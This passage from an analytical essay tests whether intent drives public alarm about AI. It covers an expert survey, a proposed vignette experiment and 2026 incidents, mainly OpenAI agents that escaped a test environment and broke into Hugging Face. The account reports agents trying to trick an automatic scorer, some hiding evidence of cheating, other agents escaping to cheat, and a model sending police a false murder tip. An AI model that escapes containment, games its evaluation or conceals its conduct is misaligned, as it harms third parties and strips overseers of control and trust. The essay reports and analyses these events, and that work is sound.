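Specialists also disagree about whether AI could turn on people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and took catastrophe more seriously.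 Overall, 51 per cent expected such drives to emerge, and 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own.

Gilbert would predict this pattern, but bias isn't needed to explain it. A system that pursues its own goals would be harder to stop than one without goals, so people who expect such systems have good reason to worry more. The two camps disagree about what engineers will build, whereas Gilbert's claim is about how people react to dangers of the same size. The sample is also weak, because only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

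People can see AI as a tool and still take its dangers seriously. Although 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field suggests that communication should start with those ideas, though people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them.

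### A test that varies only intent

Comparing a scheming machine with a reckless company changes the kind of culprit as well as the intent. A stricter experiment would keep the same machine, company and disaster in every version. Suppose participants read that there is a 1 per cent chance that, in five years' time, an AI system running the national grid will cause a blackout that kills 20,000 people. They would then read one of three causes:

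1. **Accident:** the system misreads a sensor and shuts down the grid by mistake.
2. **Foreseen side effect:** the system cuts the power to protect its efficiency score. It predicts the deaths but does not aim at them.
3. **Intended harm:** the system cuts the power in order to kill people who might switch it off.

To separate the effect of intent from that of suddenness, half of each group would read that the deaths come within a week, and the other half that they are spread over the following ten years.

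Probability is the hardest factor to hold constant. Whatever probability the story gives, people may decide that a plotting machine is more likely to succeed than a faulty one, or dismiss it as science fiction. Researchers should therefore ask participants for their own estimates of likelihood and impact separately, as Hoes and Gilardi did. If the estimates differed between versions, the researchers would need to rewrite the story. They should also say in every version that engineers will destroy the system afterwards, since an enemy that survives might attack again.

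The experiment would measure alarm and blame separately, ask participants to rank the threat against other national problems, and offer them a real petition to sign. It would repeat the questions some weeks later and use several different disasters, in case people react to something specific to power cuts. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,350 across all six, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 9,400 people in total, still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

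If intended harm caused more blame but no more alarm, Gilbert's explanation would fail for this kind of threat. If it caused more of both, that would be the first direct evidence for the explanation in the case of AI. If the foreseen side effect alarmed people as much as the intended harm, an agent that knowingly caused harm would be enough to alarm them, even if it didn't intend the harm. Gradual disempowerment would be difficult to test this way because its main harm is a loss of influence, and researchers have no measure of that, comparable to a death toll, to hold constant.

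## How people and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI systems acted on their own initiative in a way that would have been a crime if people had done it. The reaction is a rough test of Gilbert's theory, because agency and malice usually go together, as in terrorism, but these systems pursued a goal without any apparent wish to hurt anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

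On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

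The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies. In October, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

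METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the OpenAI agents were trying to achieve. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack. The goal that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A Hugging Face employee came to a similar view from the company's own records, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

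The break-in therefore resembles the mine whose owners divert a river because they want the water. The agents entered another company's computers on purpose, but they did so to get a better score. Some also tried to hide evidence of their cheating, although the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings need some caution because the investigating team had three members and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out.

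How well the case tests Gilbert's theory also depends on what the public thought the agents wanted. Many news reports said the AI had "gone rogue", and someone who read only those may have thought it was quite malicious.

### What officials and companies did

State officials reacted within two weeks. In a letter reported on 4 August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to keep all records of the intrusion and accused it of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 9 September. The Republican senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, and Democrats sent questions too.

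OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted some of its cybersecurity testing. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with several US government websites, and it delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

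On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to voluntary safety principles, such as working with independent auditors, but Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores them. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, and two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

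The break-in did not prompt all of these responses. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The break-in did not start the investigation but may have widened it, since the subpoenas asked for documents about safety incidents. Employees of AI companies published a letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, but it concerned how fast companies were automating AI research. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and gave adults dangerous advice.

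The letters from state attorneys general and senators were clearly responses to the break-in, as was the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. All of these were attempts to find out what one company did or to make it change. None was a general rule for AI companies, and Congress had not agreed on one by early October.

Even so, the response was large for an event that killed nobody. The novelty of the attack is a likelier reason than malice, because criminals often break into companies' computers to steal, and few of those cases lead to a Senate inquiry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" and thought it was the first case of something so autonomous carrying out such an attack.

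People may also have reacted to what the attack implied about the future. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the METR report, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and doubted that there would be another warning before it was too late. If she is even partly right, it was reasonable to be more concerned than the damage to Hugging Face alone would justify.

### Whom people blamed

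Some people blamed the machines. An explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, presents itself as an account of why 700 AI agents "committed a felony" and treats them much like a crowd of human accomplices. It reports that about 20 agents considered whether to take part and that three considered warning a human, but that none did.

Officials mostly blamed the company or the people who run it. The state attorneys general wrote of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

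California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face hack was only one of 80 known incidents. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, rather than the AI itself, and dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok." Climate campaigners similarly argued that particular oil companies caused warming.

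*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". People tend to blame those who should have foreseen a harm, and some evidence supports the accusation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If the problem is that common, competition between the laboratories may be partly to blame, but that doesn't excuse a company for ignoring its own warnings.

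The victim was more forgiving than the officials. On the day OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed the company had no malicious intent. Officials blamed OpenAI anyway, which supports the looser reading of Gilbert's theory, in which a careless culprit is enough to cause alarm.

Officials' tendency to blame companies also fits the experiments in which people held a company more responsible for an offensive advertisement when an AI system, rather than an employee, had designed it. But officials have a practical reason to blame companies, because nobody can subpoena an AI agent or make it pay damages. Whom they blame is therefore weak evidence about what alarmed them or anyone else.

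Pollsters have asked about responsibility in more general terms. In September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In early October, 57 per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. Many people evidently blame whoever failed to prevent a danger, as people angry about climate change often do.

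### Polls before and after July

In the Reuters poll that ended on 5 October, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. About the same share had said so in August 2025, nearly a year before the July break-in. If a machine with its own goals is especially alarming, that share should have risen after the break-in.

Other polls are consistent with a modest rise in concern. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll included only about 1,300 people, so a three-point change could easily be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. By then an Anthropic researcher had publicly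 resigned over the risk of extinction and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, so a rise in concern might have had little to do with the Hugging Face incident.

Concern was also high before the incidents. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven percentage points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Chapman University asks Americans what they are afraid of, which comes closer to measuring alarm than most polls do. In its April 2026 survey, about 52 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and 50 per cent that it would harm the economy, according to the Greek news site Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026). Those fears ranked third and seventh in the survey, and were about as common as the fear that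 a loved one would become seriously ill.

AI can cause economic harm without anyone intending it, so the last of those figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need an enemy to feel alarmed. However, the most common fears were of corrupt government officials, at 61 per cent, and a new world war, at 58 per cent. Both involve people who do harm knowingly or on purpose.

In an October poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked how great a risk several possible consequences of AI posed. The table gives results reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

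| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Hacking ranked first among the risks people were asked about, a few months after AI agents had been in the news for doing it. But almost twice as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to decide for themselves as saw a high risk of extinction. Losing that ability is close to gradual disempowerment. People were asked how likely these risks were, not how much the risks alarmed them.

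CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) offers some support for Gilbert. In a mid-September poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Even after AI agents escaped over the summer, people may therefore still worry more about human malice than about AI acting on its own, though human malice is also more familiar.

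The gap between the parties had widened since the earlier surveys. In YouGov's September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. According to *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026), Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies. The division is still much smaller than the division over climate change, but it suggests that party loyalty could come to affect concern about AI in the same way.

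Reactions also differed between countries. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*, a Russian news report, describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. A Gallup researcher said nobody could yet explain the pattern. The survey measured attitudes to AI in general, but these would probably vary less between countries if alarm at AI came mainly from a universal human instinct about agents.

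### Young workers and data centres

Job losses caused by AI would, unlike the break-in, build up slowly and have no obvious perpetrator. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

Economists dispute the cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could also have hurt young people in fields such as software. Even if AI is responsible, a manager who gives a beginner's work to a chatbot usually wants to save money, and may not think about the young person who would have got the job.

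The legal response has been slight. California's ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone protects people who already have jobs, but not graduates who can't get hired. Asked about voters' fears for their jobs, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's priority was a booming economy in which workers have many opportunities.

The public is concerned about AI. In the October Reuters poll, 84 per cent of voters saw it as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74 per cent), large corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent), all of which give people somebody to resent. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same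 of protecting the workforce. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main worry about AI was losing his job, but he also said that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people.

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, complicate the comparison. They use a lot of electricity and water and can be noisy. Nobody builds them to disturb the neighbours, yet they provoked some of the strongest measures of the year. In the elections of 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against them, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

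In a survey of 1,000 Americans that August, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and the industry. Most of the reasons concerned local side effects. Free riding was also less of a problem than it is with emissions, because local voters keep most of the benefit of a ban.

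### Agency, suddenness, illegality and certainty

The table compares these harms on four features that might explain the difference in response. The entries are again rough judgments.

| Harm | Did an AI act on its own? | Sudden | Clearly illegal | Cause certain | Main official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people had done it | Yes | Inquiries and a state lawsuit |
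| Chatbot harm to users | Disputed | In some cases | Disputed in court | Disputed | Lawsuits by at least eight states |
| Nuisance from data centres | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Local bans and temporary halts |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | No | No | No | Disputed | Little |

Agency may help explain why the break-in became such big news, since a computer fault that exposed the same files would probably have attracted less attention. But people will also support strict measures against threats that lack agency, as they did with data centres. Agency also did not clearly make the public more worried about losing control of AI than about losing jobs.

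Suddenness distinguishes the break-in from the employment gap just as well. The attack took days, and reporters could cover it as an event, while the gap opened over several years and appears only in statistics. Data centres fall between the two because the nuisance is continuous but each proposal to build one gives neighbours a date and place to object.

Illegality best explains the form the official response took. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime, and consumer protection law already allowed states and the FTC to demand documents from a company that might have misled the public. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta relied on existing public nuisance law and a claim of deception. No law requires a firm to hire as many graduates as it did last year, so an official who wanted to act on the employment gap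 would first have to persuade a legislature to pass one, which takes longer even when the public is alarmed.

Certainty about the cause probably also affects the response. The cause of the employment gap among young workers is uncertain, but the cause is clear for the break-in and mostly clear for data centres. The chatbot lawsuits are an exception because OpenAI contests them, but they involve individual victims whose conversations a court can read. Five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, OpenAI said that its models had carried it out, and it later published a technical report. No firm is likely to make a similar admission about the employment gap, because each contributes only a small part of it and may not know it.
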